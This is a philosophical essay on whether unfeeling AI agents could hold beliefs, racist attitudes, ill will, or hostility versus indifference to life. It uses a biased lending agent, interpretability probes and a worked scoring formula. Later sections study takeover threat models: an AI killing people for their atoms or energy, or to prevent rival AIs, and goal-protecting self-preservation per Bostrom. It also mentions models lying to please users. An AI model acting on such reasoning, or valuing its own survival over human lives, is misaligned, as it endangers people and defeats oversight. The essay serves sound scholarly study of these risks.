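Schwitzgebel imagines a case on which the representational and dispositional views disagree. Andi has a sentence in her Belief Box that means "giraffes are born six feet tall", but if you asked her how tall they are at birth, she would guess three feet at most, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her they were taller. A representationalist who thinks the sentence is enough for belief must say that Andi believes giraffes are born six feet tall. On the dispositional view she doesn't, because nothing she would say, do or feel fits that belief.

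### Removing the feelings

The landlord's zombie twin has all his behavioural dispositions and none of his experiences. The representational, functional and interpretationist definitions of belief do not by themselves rule out that the twin believes the minority damages flats. On Schwitzgebel's view, behavioural dispositions and experiences are both important parts of belief. The twin has only the dispositions, so he is at best an in-between case of a believer. Schwitzgebel includes experiences because people care about them when they ask what somebody believes. For example, we want to know what a friend would privately think of a birthday present as well as what she would say about it.

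He also thinks that contrary feelings count more heavily against a belief than a lack of feeling does. If someone acted as though plaid dungarees were hideous but secretly felt delight at every pair, most of us would hesitate to say that the person found them hideous. People's intuitions about zombies are probably more divided.

Schwitzgebel expects researchers to go on disagreeing about which machines are conscious, so he proposes a substitute concept, "belief\*", that doesn't require experience. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked, often states it when it is relevant to something else the model is writing, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it writes next. These tendencies must also be fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.

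These conditions are not easy to meet even when feeling is not required. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then cobalt a few lines later. He concluded that models at the time probably had no belief\* on such matters, though they did much better on common knowledge. He also noted that the situation was changing fast.

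The lending agent says that race is irrelevant to credit but sets rates as though race mattered, so it doesn't clearly believe\* either that applicants of one race are unreliable or that race is irrelevant. Schwitzgebel's conditions for language models concern only text, but he also describes a nursing robot that we would naturally say "knows" where the pills are if it rolls straight to the right drawer. So if a machine can act, its actions count as well as its text. A human loan officer who said one thing and did the other would also be an in-between case. The racist belief is hard to attribute here because the agent is inconsistent, and that would be a problem even if it had feelings.

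### Whether meaning depends on consciousness

Some philosophers think that nothing could have beliefs without consciousness. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle defended the connection principle, which holds that an unconscious state can be a genuine mental state about something only if it could in principle become conscious. On this view, a sleeping landlord still has his beliefs because he could wake up and think them, but his zombie twin, who is never conscious, has none.

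Searle's argument relies on the fact that we always think of things under some aspect. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although water and H₂O are the same substance. Searle held that no description of the person's behaviour or neurons fully settles which they want. How things seem from their own point of view settles it, so an unconscious desire can have an aspect only if it could give rise to a conscious one.

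Aspects matter for prejudice because an agent might treat the same people badly as residents of a postcode, as bearers of certain surnames or as members of a race, and only in the last case is its reason plainly racial. A functionalist can reply to Searle that aspects affect what an agent would do. For example, someone who wants water but knows no chemistry will ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O". Similarly, researchers could give the lending agent applications that have neutral names but state the applicant's race. If its offers changed in the same way as before, it would be responding to more than names. Searle could answer that this only shows how the agent sorts applicants, and that sorting people by race is not the same as thinking of them as having one. They disagree about whether there is any further fact about an agent's thoughts once we know everything it would do and infer.

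Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold that the mind's ability to be about anything originally comes from experience. But most of a person's beliefs are not part of their experience at any given moment. Uriah Kriegel answers that states outside consciousness can have a derived meaning, which depends on how a conscious interpreter would read them. On this version, the lending agent's internal states might be about race in the way that marks on a map are about a city. That seems too little for prejudice, since a racist pamphlet also has derived meaning.

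Many other philosophers explain meaning without mentioning experience. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of these debates, describes two conditions on which such theories have converged. An internal state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use this information to guide what it does. A representation must also be able to be wrong. To explain how it can be, philosophers usually ask what the state is for. Suppose both flies and bees set off a certain state in a frog's brain. If the frog's ancestors survived because the state helped them catch flies, then it represents flies, and a bee that sets it off has caused an error. If it represented "fly or bee" instead, neither insect would cause an error. In a language model, training could play the part of evolution by preserving the states that help the model produce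 accurate text.

A defender of phenomenal intentionality would say that this describes tracking rather than meaning. If that is right, and machines have no experiences, then no machine has racist or fair-minded attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein largely set such theories aside because it is hard to tell whether AI systems could have the properties the theories require. Even these theories, though, require phenomenal consciousness rather than sentience, so a machine that had visual experiences but no pleasures or pains might still have beliefs.

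### Desire and pleasure

Ill will is a desire that things go badly for someone, so an agent without feeling can have it only if desire does not require feeling. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and cannot act but have thoughts and feelings about the weather. They seem to want sunshine, because it would please them and its absence would disappoint them. Strawson concluded from such cases that desire is more closely connected to feeling than to action.

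The Weather Watchers example shows at most that feeling can be enough for desire without any ability to act, not that desire requires feeling. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting" from "liking" and argues that addicts can want a drug more while enjoying it less. They presumably still feel a craving, so someone who ties desire to feeling could appeal to the craving instead of pleasure. But many everyday desires involve little feeling of any sort, such as a clerk's desire to finish one form before starting the next.

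Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition of wanting, which doesn't mention feeling. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this standard, an agent that charged one race more to make its members poorer would have ill will towards them, even if it felt nothing.

Butlin's stricter account, which Millière and Buckner report, also does not require feeling. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal. To have desires, it must also have learned a coherent set of goals and use them in practical reasoning. Most agents built on language models do not meet this standard because designers specify their goals. The lending agent's racial tilt is unusual because no designer specified it and it presumably came from training. But the tilt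 still would not count as a desire if the agent never used it as a premise in its reasoning.

### Hatred and contempt

Hatred is harder to separate from feeling than belief or desire is. A man can hate his neighbour even while asleep, because hatred is more like a standing tendency to feel angry at the neighbour's noise, tense when they meet and pleased when the neighbour's roof leaks. Without those feelings, he would only tend to think badly of the neighbour and work against him. In Schwitzgebel's terms, feelings are a much larger part of the characteristic pattern for hatred than for the belief that Paris is the capital of France. Defining "hatred\*" on the model of belief\* would therefore leave out more of the word's ordinary meaning than belief\* does.

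William James made a similar point about emotion in 1884. He argued that if we imagine a strong emotion and subtract every feeling of its bodily symptoms, only a cold and neutral intellectual state remains. Martha Nussbaum, by contrast, holds that emotions are judgements about things that matter to a person's own flourishing, and that no particular feeling is essential to them. Someone can be angry with a colleague for weeks without a continuously racing heart. If Nussbaum is right, an agent without the usual feelings might still hate. However, it would have to judge that the hated group threatened its own flourishing, and it is unclear what flourishing would mean for a lending agent.

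None of this prevents an unfeeling agent from having ill will. If it had a settled goal that members of some race should fare badly, "hatred" might be the wrong word, but Garcia's definition of racism doesn't require hatred. The agent would fit Blum's category of antipathy less clearly, because aiming to harm people is not obviously the same as disliking them.

Contempt seems to need less feeling than hatred. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that we have contempt for things we neither desire nor hate, and he described it as an immobility of the heart. Philosophers now more often treat contempt as an emotion that presents someone as low in status, but much contemptuous behaviour consists of omissions, such as not listening to people or not thinking they are owed an explanation. An agent could behave this way because it ranked some people below others. The omissions alone would not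 be enough, since a thermostat doesn't listen to people either and has no contempt for them. To show contempt, an agent must be able to take people seriously and fail to do so for some of them.

### Unconscious emotion

We sometimes say that a man hated his brother for years without knowing it. If this is literally true, hatred may not need feeling. Sigmund Freud did much to make such remarks familiar, but in his 1915 essay *The Unconscious* he held that awareness is essential to an emotion. He thought that when we speak of an unconscious emotion, the person often has the feeling but has connected it with the wrong idea. The psychologist Gerald Clore argued in 1994 that emotions are never unconscious, although the processes that cause them often are.

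Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger reported some of the best-known evidence for the opposite view in 2005. They showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but reported no difference in how they felt. The researchers concluded that the faces had caused an unconscious emotional reaction.

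However, the participants may have had a faint feeling that they failed to notice or report, which in Block's terms would be phenomenal consciousness without access. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has a different objection to calling such reactions emotions. He argues that brain circuits can detect a threat and prepare the body for it without any fear, and that researchers have caused confusion by calling them fear circuits. Someone who shares his view could accept that the reactions in the drink experiment were unfelt but deny that they were emotions.

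Even if the participants did have an unfelt emotion, they felt emotions at other times, so their case does not show that an agent could have emotions without ever feeling any. Searle's principle allows for unconscious hatred in someone who could come to feel it, but not in a zombie.

### Implicit bias as a test case

Like the lending agent, people with implicit biases reject racism when asked but tend to treat some groups worse. In *Am I A Racist?*, Levy asks whether this makes them racists. The question applies to Levy himself, who shows moderate bias on the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words. Most white Americans respond faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. Levy considers three kinds of account, which locate racism in beliefs (doxastic), in behaviour, or in feelings and similar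 attitudes (affective).

On the standard view, implicit biases are mere associations, like the one between salt and pepper, from which no conclusions follow. Garcia relied on this view when he denied that implicitly biased people are racist. Levy thinks the view is probably false. In one study, people offered more for a sweater that a celebrity had supposedly worn, but their offers fell if they learned that someone had washed it since. Associations alone don't explain the fall, because people associate washing with good things.

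Still, implicit attitudes respond to evidence much less well than beliefs. In another study, researchers told participants that members of one invented group mostly did good things and members of another mostly did bad things. The researchers then said they had mixed up the groups. Participants reversed their stated opinions, but their implicit attitudes did not change. Implicit processes also seem insensitive to the word "not". People preferred sugar from a jar labelled "sucrose" to sugar from one labelled "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Levy concludes that implicit attitudes lie somewhere between associations and beliefs. A sincere egalitarian with an implicit bias is therefore not a racist on a belief-based account, though the bias still supports a weak and tentative "yes" to the question of whether they are racist.

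For behaviour, Levy cites an analysis of many studies in which test scores correlated at 0.148 with discriminatory behaviour, and so accounted for about 2.2 per cent of the variation in it. A rival analysis found a correlation of 0.236, or about 5.6 per cent. In both, explicit attitudes explained much more. Levy again answers "no", with the qualification that even an effect this small can produce thousands of acts of discrimination a day in a large population.

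The feelings involved in implicit bias also tend to be mild. Many people startle more strongly at Black faces, for example, which suggests some fear or anxiety. Levy points out that one can be anxious around people and still wish them well, but that it is much harder to hate them and wish them well. He groups Garcia's account with the affective ones, although Garcia calls it volitional. On an affective account, the answer to whether Levy himself is a racist is, he says, "perhaps, a little".

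Not all of Levy's reasons for saying "no" apply to a machine. His argument about belief depends on his having egalitarian convictions that control most of what he does. The lending agent states that race is irrelevant to credit, but this would similarly count in its favour only if the statement reflected something that guided its decisions. If its developers merely trained it to produce the statement, it has no egalitarian belief to weigh against its bias.

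The argument about behaviour depends on implicit bias explaining little of human conduct. Bias could easily explain more of the conduct of a machine with a narrow job. If an agent does almost nothing but set interest rates, and regularly sets them higher for one race, its bias affects most of its conduct. An agent without feelings has no anxiety about any race, but it also has no warmth towards anyone. It is not racist on an affective account, but only because such accounts don't apply to it. Goodwill could still count in its favour if goodwill is a desire and desires don't require feeling.

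The experiment with the mixed-up groups suggests a way to test the lending agent. Researchers could give it statistics that linked race with default, then tell it the statistics were wrong and see whether its offers changed. If its offers stayed the same, its bias would resemble a human implicit attitude. If they changed, the bias would be more like a belief, and on a doxastic account the agent would be closer to racism even though it would be easier to correct.

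### What language models represent

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and stable dispositions to act, since nearly every theory of belief and desire requires one or both. One of their main examples for representation is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple programs that predict some fact from a network's internal activity alone. The probes predicted whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

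This result did not establish that Othello-GPT itself kept track of the board, because the probe might have recovered the list of moves from the network's activity and computed the position from them. The researchers therefore altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein argue from such evidence that language models meet the main conditions of naturalistic theories of representation. They acknowledge that later work suggests Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. They also say a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to a degree, though they think language models meet them much better.

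None of these findings depends on whether the network feels anything. If a naturalistic theory is correct, an unfeeling agent could represent a race, which would make it a better candidate for racism than the screening formula. But an agent can represent a race without having a negative attitude towards it. For example, a model that detects hate speech must represent racist claims to recognise them, but it need not accept them.

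### Whether their dispositions are stable

Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about dispositions to act. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a language model's behaviour, and they call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that such models have beliefs and desires. One response is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its contradictory statements are lies that serve this goal.

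Agents that use tools offer richer evidence. A coding agent can write a plan, carry it out over many steps and revise it when a test fails, and it is easy to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and intentions. But users give such agents their goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that current agents begin each session without memories of the last. They find the evidence inconclusive. Millière and Buckner describe a wider range of opinion in the literature. Some philosophers regard talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. But Cappelen and Dever argue that since we are justified in saying that language models answer questions, we are also justified in attributing to them the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

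Instability may be less of a problem for attributing prejudice than for attributing other attitudes. Suppose the lending agent's tone and stated opinions vary between conversations, but it offers one group worse terms in nearly all of them. That tendency would then be among its most stable dispositions. If each conversation created a new agent, many agents would have the same tendency. But they might still lack the rest of the pattern that characterises a racist attitude, such as expecting these applicants to lie or discounting good news about them. On the dispositional view, a single stable tendency does not amount to an attitude, just as a habit of arriving late is not in itself contempt for one's hosts. An interpretationist might add that if "it raises the rate for applicants with these names" predicts the agent's behaviour well enough, there is no need to mention beliefs.

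### Probes for belief

Researchers look inside language models partly because the models' behaviour is limited evidence of belief. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* gives the example of a person who keeps investing in the S&P stock index. We infer that they expect it to rise even if they never say so, whereas a basic language model only produces text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief. The state should track the truth (accuracy) and fit logically with the model's other such states (coherence). The same method should find it in different subject areas (uniformity), and the model should use it to produce its output (use).

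According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), one probe used activity from a middle layer of the model Llama-3-8B to separate unambiguous truths from lies with 94 per cent accuracy. But in work by Levinstein and Herrmann that Millière and Buckner describe, probes trained to detect true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Those probes may have learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

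Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions and got more encouraging results. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and their behaviour changed reliably when the researchers altered their activity along the directions that probes had found. The models were only moderately coherent. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subject areas. Mendozza and Søgaard take these results to support the view that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

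Uniformity would be especially important in a search for racist beliefs. Nobody knows in advance whether the lending agent believes that applicants of one race are unreliable, so researchers could not train a probe on the right answer. They would have to train it on uncontroversial claims, perhaps about cities and chemical elements, and trust it to work on claims about race.

A dispositionalist would object to inferring attitudes directly from internal states, however good the probe. Researchers might find that the agent represents a racist claim as true but never acts accordingly, as with Andi and her giraffes. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition partly answers this objection, because it excludes states that have no effect on the output. But if researchers change an agent's offers by altering a state artificially, they have shown only that the state can influence the offers. They would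 also need evidence that it normally does so when the agent reads an application.

The agent's own explanations may not help much either. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, a paper under review when it appeared in June, Freedman and Toni (2026) report that language models make decisions as if they prioritized certain attributes, but have only limited ability to identify those attributes. If this holds for loan applications, the lending agent could leave race out of its explanations without concealing anything, and its denial that race matters would be weak evidence that it has no racist attitude.

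## The difference between hostility and indifference to living things

An artificial planner that kills a village's people and animals to build a solar farm may have no opinion of them. A survivor might well call it hostile to life, but whether it was hostile or indifferent depends on what part the deaths played in its choice.

### Four ways to cause a death

A falling rock may kill a hiker or a beetle, but it has no information about either. The planner would likewise have no information about the villagers if its maps showed only slope and sunlight. It would be ignorant of them rather than indifferent to them, though its designers might be at fault for giving it such maps.

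An indifferent agent represents living things but gives them no weight in its choices. Suppose the planner's survey lists forty houses and a herd of goats, and the planner predicts that the inhabitants will die under its bulldozers. If that prediction makes no difference to how it ranks the sites, the planner is indifferent. A flood model can forecast deaths too, but it isn't indifferent to them, because it doesn't choose anything.

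Other agents harm living things as a means to something else. The planner might kill the villagers to stop them pulling up the panels, or burn their orchards to power its machines. It would do neither if a fence could protect the panels, or diesel could power the machines, more easily. People call an enemy soldier hostile even if he shoots only to take a hill and wishes nobody ill. If hostility means treating harm as a reason to act, his hostility is derivative, because the harm is a reason to shoot only while it helps him take the hill.

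An agent may count harm to living things as a gain in itself. It would choose an inhabited site over an equally good empty one, and would keep killing after that stopped serving any other goal. This is hostility in the full sense, and it is also ill will if desires don't have to be felt.

These agents may all act the same way in one situation, but they would act differently if circumstances changed. Suppose the villagers are away at a festival when the bulldozers arrive. An indifferent planner clears the site and doesn't look for them. A planner that aims to prevent sabotage looks for them if it expects them back, but stops if they move to another continent. A fully hostile planner follows them there if doing so takes few enough resources.

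### A worked example

An invented example, with numbers that come from no source, shows how little a choice can reveal. An agent scores each plan by its output, minus a weight w for every death:

score = output − w × deaths

The agent counts deaths as a loss if w is positive, gives them no weight if w is zero, and counts them as a gain if w is negative. It has three plans.

| Plan | Output | Deaths | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = −0.1 |
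|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 100 | 95 | 105 |
| B | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| C | 99 | 50 | 99 | 94 | 104 |

An agent with w = 0.1 chooses B, and nobody dies. The indifferent agent (w = 0) chooses A and is neutral between B and C. The hostile agent (w = −0.1) also chooses A, but it prefers C to B, although C produces no more than B and kills fifty.

An observer who saw an agent choose A could not tell whether it was hostile or indifferent. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because A beats C by one unit at every weight, so neither agent would choose C while A was available. The observer would have to take A away. The hostile agent would then choose C, while the indifferent agent might choose either B or C. To check that an agent is neutral, the observer could add a thousandth of a unit to the output of B. An indifferent agent would then always choose B, and it would switch to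 C if C got the extra thousandth instead. Experimenters can set up choices like these, but they seldom arise in incidents with real systems.

An agent needs little regard for life to save the fifty. It chooses B over A when 99 is greater than 100 − 50w, or when w is above 0.02. In general, the threshold is the extra output divided by the number of deaths. An agent with w at 0.01 gives lives some weight but still chooses A, by 99.5 to 99. It is not indifferent, and it would choose B over C, but it shows disregard if lives are due more weight than that. Choosing A is therefore compatible with hostility, indifference or weak concern.

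Hostility also makes an agent willing to give up output to cause harm, which an indifferent agent would never do. At w = −0.1, the hostile agent values fifty deaths as much as five units of output, so it would prefer any plan that killed the fifty and produced more than 94 units to the harmless plan B.

The formula has no separate term for harm as a means, because any usefulness of the deaths is already counted in the output. An agent with w at zero chooses A whether A yields its extra unit because the dead can't interfere or because it uses a quicker way of clearing the ground that happens to kill people. The agent needs no further attitude to kill people on purpose when killing them is useful.

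### Indifference and atoms

In an often-quoted remark from a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". He meant a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares explains why an AI might kill living things without hating them. Living things contain energy, and an indifferent AI would consider only whether it could get more energy from them than it used to collect it. It could also enclose the sun to capture its output, which would freeze the Earth. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, so the first would have a reason to kill them before they did. The freezing would be a side effect, whereas killing for energy or to prevent rivals would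 serve the AI's goals.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubts in the first comment on the post that indifference is the most likely cause of such a disaster. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the gain. In the worked example, if A's output were only a billionth greater than B's, instead of one unit greater, the threshold for saving the fifty would fall from 0.02 to about 0.000000002. Christiano thinks AI systems are more likely to kill everyone because they are fighting one another, because they are still weak and need to win a takeover, or because they have some other preference, such as not liking humans very much.

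Soares replies that his post is about an AI that does not care at all, and he is right that if an AI gives deaths a weight of exactly zero, any advantage is enough reason for it to kill. He and his critic have only rival guesses about how machines form preferences, so they cannot settle whether a real AI would have a weight of exactly zero. Soares thinks it would be almost as hard to make an AI care slightly as to make it share human values fully. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a slight concern might be for something only roughly like us. An AI might preserve human beings but edit them to suit its other preferences. A single weight on deaths leaves out this problem because it assumes that the agent and its victims agree about what to protect.

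### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an extremely intelligent agent could be indifferent to everything alive. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill to relieve a famine or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

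The thesis covers hostility as well as indifference. A poisoner needs to know as much about the body as a doctor does, and that knowledge is the same whether w is positive or negative. But the thesis is about whether such agents are possible, not how common they would be. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as denying that training a very capable system guarantees that the system will have any particular goal, such as human welfare.

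Indifference may be more common than hostility because most conceivable goals don't involve living things, and a goal of harming them must specify them as precisely as a goal of protecting them. However, developers don't choose goals at random from all conceivable ones. A language model is trained on text in which people love and hate one another, so it has plenty of material for learning either.

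### Whether understanding would bring concern

One might object that an agent that really understood the value of a life would be moved by it. Many philosophers accept a version of this called moral internalism, on which judging an act to be wrong involves some motive not to do it. *Against Coercion* (2026) draws the consequence that if there are objective moral truths and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with those truths whether or not its designers want it to. This conclusion is trivial if a "genuine" moral agent is defined as one that acts on moral truths, but if the agent only has to know them, someone still has to show that this knowledge would motivate it.

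Yudkowsky rejects moral internalism, the view that judging an act to be right necessarily gives an agent some motivation to do it. In an exchange that Caplan (2016) reproduces, he lists the falsity of this view as part of the orthogonality thesis. Caplan, an economist, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice" but finds the rest of the list too full of jargon to judge.

Bostrom's argument assumes less than Yudkowsky's. He notes that his thesis gets support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but he thinks it would survive if Hume were wrong. An agent might have moral beliefs that motivated it but stronger desires that overrode them. A very intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs and desires. Even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts would act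 on them, an agent could lack a faculty needed for full understanding and still plan superbly. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be excellent at working out how to get what he wants.

These replies allow that a superintelligence could be indifferent, but if full comprehension always motivates, as the last reply holds, then an indifferent agent has failed to comprehend something. It might predict the fifty deaths and describe the mourners accurately without grasping that the deaths matter. Its indifference would then come partly from ignorance, though of a much stranger kind than that of a planner with a bad map.

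Internalism, at least in its more plausible forms, would not stop the agent from killing the fifty. Most internalists allow that other desires can outweigh a moral motive, since people often do what they think is wrong. In the example, internalism would rule out a weight of exactly zero in an agent that judged the killing wrong, but not a weight of 0.01, at which the agent still chooses A. It would not rule out hostility either, because an agent could have a moral motive to spare people and a stronger desire to see them dead.

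*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) treats working out what is right and intending to do it as separate capacities, and defines both by their functions, without reference to feeling. By these definitions, an agent could have one capacity without the other. Lu offers the definitions as a working proposal, so they show at most that the separation is coherent. They also require a moral intention to rest on principles the agent has derived for itself. Lu says that a driverless car that avoids human shapes has no moral intention, because it follows rules that programmers gave it.

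By the same standard, an agent whose programmer typed in w = 0.1 would not really care about the people it spared. But hostility does not seem to have to be derived from a principle. A boy whose parents taught him to hate the neighbours really does hate them, even though he did not derive his hatred from any principle. An agent could likewise be hostile even if its programmer simply typed in w = −0.1.

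### Evidence from existing models

Some writers argue that existing AI systems are evidence against Bostrom's picture. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) expresses doubt that a superintelligent agent would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions. It reports a conversation with a language model about a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research, and gave moral reasons.

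*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) goes further and claims that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems seem to acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. The paper also includes a language model's analysis of why machines in science fiction make bad decisions. Misinterpreted directives account for 14.8 per cent, utilitarian calculation for 14.6 per cent and lack of empathy for only 0.5 per cent. If this analysis is right, better understanding should prevent some of these decisions, at least in fiction.

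None of this refutes a claim about what is possible. Developers trained these models on human text and usually tuned them to reject plans of this kind, so the models' good answers are little evidence about agents with other origins. The answers suggest that a very capable machine is less likely to kill people because it has misunderstood a simple request. They are weaker evidence about concern, since a model can predict which answer people want without giving lives any weight when it acts. Separate experiments test whether language models give lives weight in their actions.

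Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects on different grounds. He argues that a real situation offers more possible plans than any computer could examine, and that an intelligence without values couldn't tell which were relevant. He thinks language models avoid this difficulty because they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs a sense of relevance. But an agent can recognize what is relevant to its goal without caring about the creatures involved, as an ivory poacher does when hunting elephants.

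### Having something to lose

Heylighen also denies that language models have any goals of their own, for reasons similar to those the philosopher Hans Jonas gave in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts by staying as it is, but an organism must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings or die. Its existence therefore depends on what it does, and events can go well or badly for it. Jonas thought that concern begins with this dependence. He criticised the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, for describing a homing torpedo as purposeful because it corrects its own course. Reaching its target makes no difference to the torpedo, and the purpose belongs to the people who launched it.

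Enactivists such as Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo developed this into a theory of mind in which cognition grows out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. One of their examples is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food because bacteria need it, not because of its chemistry alone. Di Paolo added that to make sense of its surroundings, an organism must not only produce itself but also respond to whether it is getting closer to breaking down.

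Heylighen gives the theory an evolutionary basis. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste rejects the poison before natural selection can eliminate the animal for eating it. Rivers and billiard balls have no such sense and do not care what happens to them. He concludes that language models have no drive to survive or dominate, because they produce their outputs for people and take their goals from users' prompts.

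If only a being with its own existence at stake can care about anything, the planner can be neither hostile nor neglectful. The deaths it causes are then like deaths from a rockfall, and any malice or carelessness belongs to the people who built or used it. A being could meet this requirement without being sentient. An oak has its existence at stake even if it feels nothing, although Jonas thought that even the simplest organisms had some kind of inner life.

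The hostile agent in the worked example is a hard case for this view. It has nothing to lose, even by being switched off. Yet it prefers C to B, and would give up almost five units of output to get fifty people killed. A rock has no such preference, and neither does the indifferent agent. Heylighen himself defines values as systematic preferences, so by his definition the hostile agent has a value, even if somebody else gave it that value.

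Suppose the agents also have something to lose, because each must earn its electricity by producing output and must buy replacements for worn-out parts. They now have to keep themselves going, though an enactivist would probably want a body that produced itself more thoroughly. Their rankings of A, B and C still need not change at any weight, because needing electricity gives them a reason to want output but no view about the deaths of others. So whatever else having a stake adds to an agent, it does not distinguish hostility from indifference. A person who has stopped caring whether he lives can likewise go on hating his neighbours.

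A follower of Jonas could answer that the man is still an organism, and that the example assumes what it needs to show. A number in a formula is no more a grudge than a torpedo's target is, and perhaps nobody can understand harm to others as harm unless things can go badly for them too. This may well be right about hatred and caring in its everyday sense. But hostility in the strict sense requires only that harm be a reason for the act. To deny that the agent is hostile in this sense, a follower of Jonas has to deny that it has any reasons, which functionalists and interpretationists would dispute. The argument therefore depends on a theory of attitudes and can't settle which theory is right.

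It is more persuasive about neglect. Neglecting people means failing to give them attention one owes them, and it is not obvious that a machine owes anybody anything. Whether it does is partly a question about blame, which P. F. Strawson connected with the quality of a person's will. An agent whose w is zero can be indifferent without being neglectful, just as a stranger who ignores your birthday has not neglected you.

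The argument does not rule out hostility in every possible machine. Bostrom points out that an agent with a goal for the future will usually have a reason to keep existing and to protect the goal from change, even if it places no value on its own survival. Enactivists could reply that the agent would then protect itself only as a means to its goal. But a machine that had to maintain itself and could fail would meet Jonas's condition for caring, and hence for hostility, so its engineers could not rely on the argument to show that it was harmless.

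### Which living things count

Giving weight to deaths means little until someone specifies whose deaths count. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer draws the boundary at sentience. He argues that a mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being kicked along a road, because it would suffer. On this view, an agent that gave no weight to grass would not be disregarding anyone's interests.

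Biocentric ethics extends moral concern to every organism. Albert Schweitzer, in *Civilization and Ethics* (1923), called for reverence for all life and refused to rank some lives above others. He allowed some killing. In his example, a farmer may mow a thousand flowers to feed his cows, but should not idly knock the head off a flower by the roadside on his way home. Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) defends biocentrism more systematically, arguing that each organism has a good of its own that others can promote or damage, whether or not it feels anything. Drought is bad for the oak itself, while rust is bad for a bulldozer only in relation to its users' purposes.

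If the planner covers a meadow that contains no sentient animals, Singer would not object on behalf of the plants, but Taylor would see a failure of respect. Hostility can likewise be directed at sentient beings or at all living things. An agent that counted suffering as a gain would ignore the meadow and might keep animals alive to prolong their suffering. One that counted death as a gain would destroy the meadow and might kill animals painlessly, and only this agent would be literally hostile to life.

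An agent might also kill wild animals because it thought their lives contained more pain than pleasure. It would prefer C to B, at least if it judged the fifty animals that died to be miserable, and it would look hostile from its choices alone. But it would regard the deaths as a benefit to the animals and would stop if it came to think their lives were good. The choice between B and C therefore tests for hostility only if the agent treats death as a harm to those who die.

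Regard for all life can be dangerous too. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, imagine an AI that counts all life forms nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Taylor anticipated such conflicts and proposed rules for resolving them, including a right to kill harmful organisms in self-defence. The scoring formula has no such rules. Suppose boiling a pot of drinking water would kill a million bacteria and save one person from cholera. If w is 0.1 for every organism, the penalty is 100,000 units for boiling the water and 0.1 for letting the person die, so the agent lets the person die.

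## Whether ill will needs moral understanding, and whether a machine could be blamed

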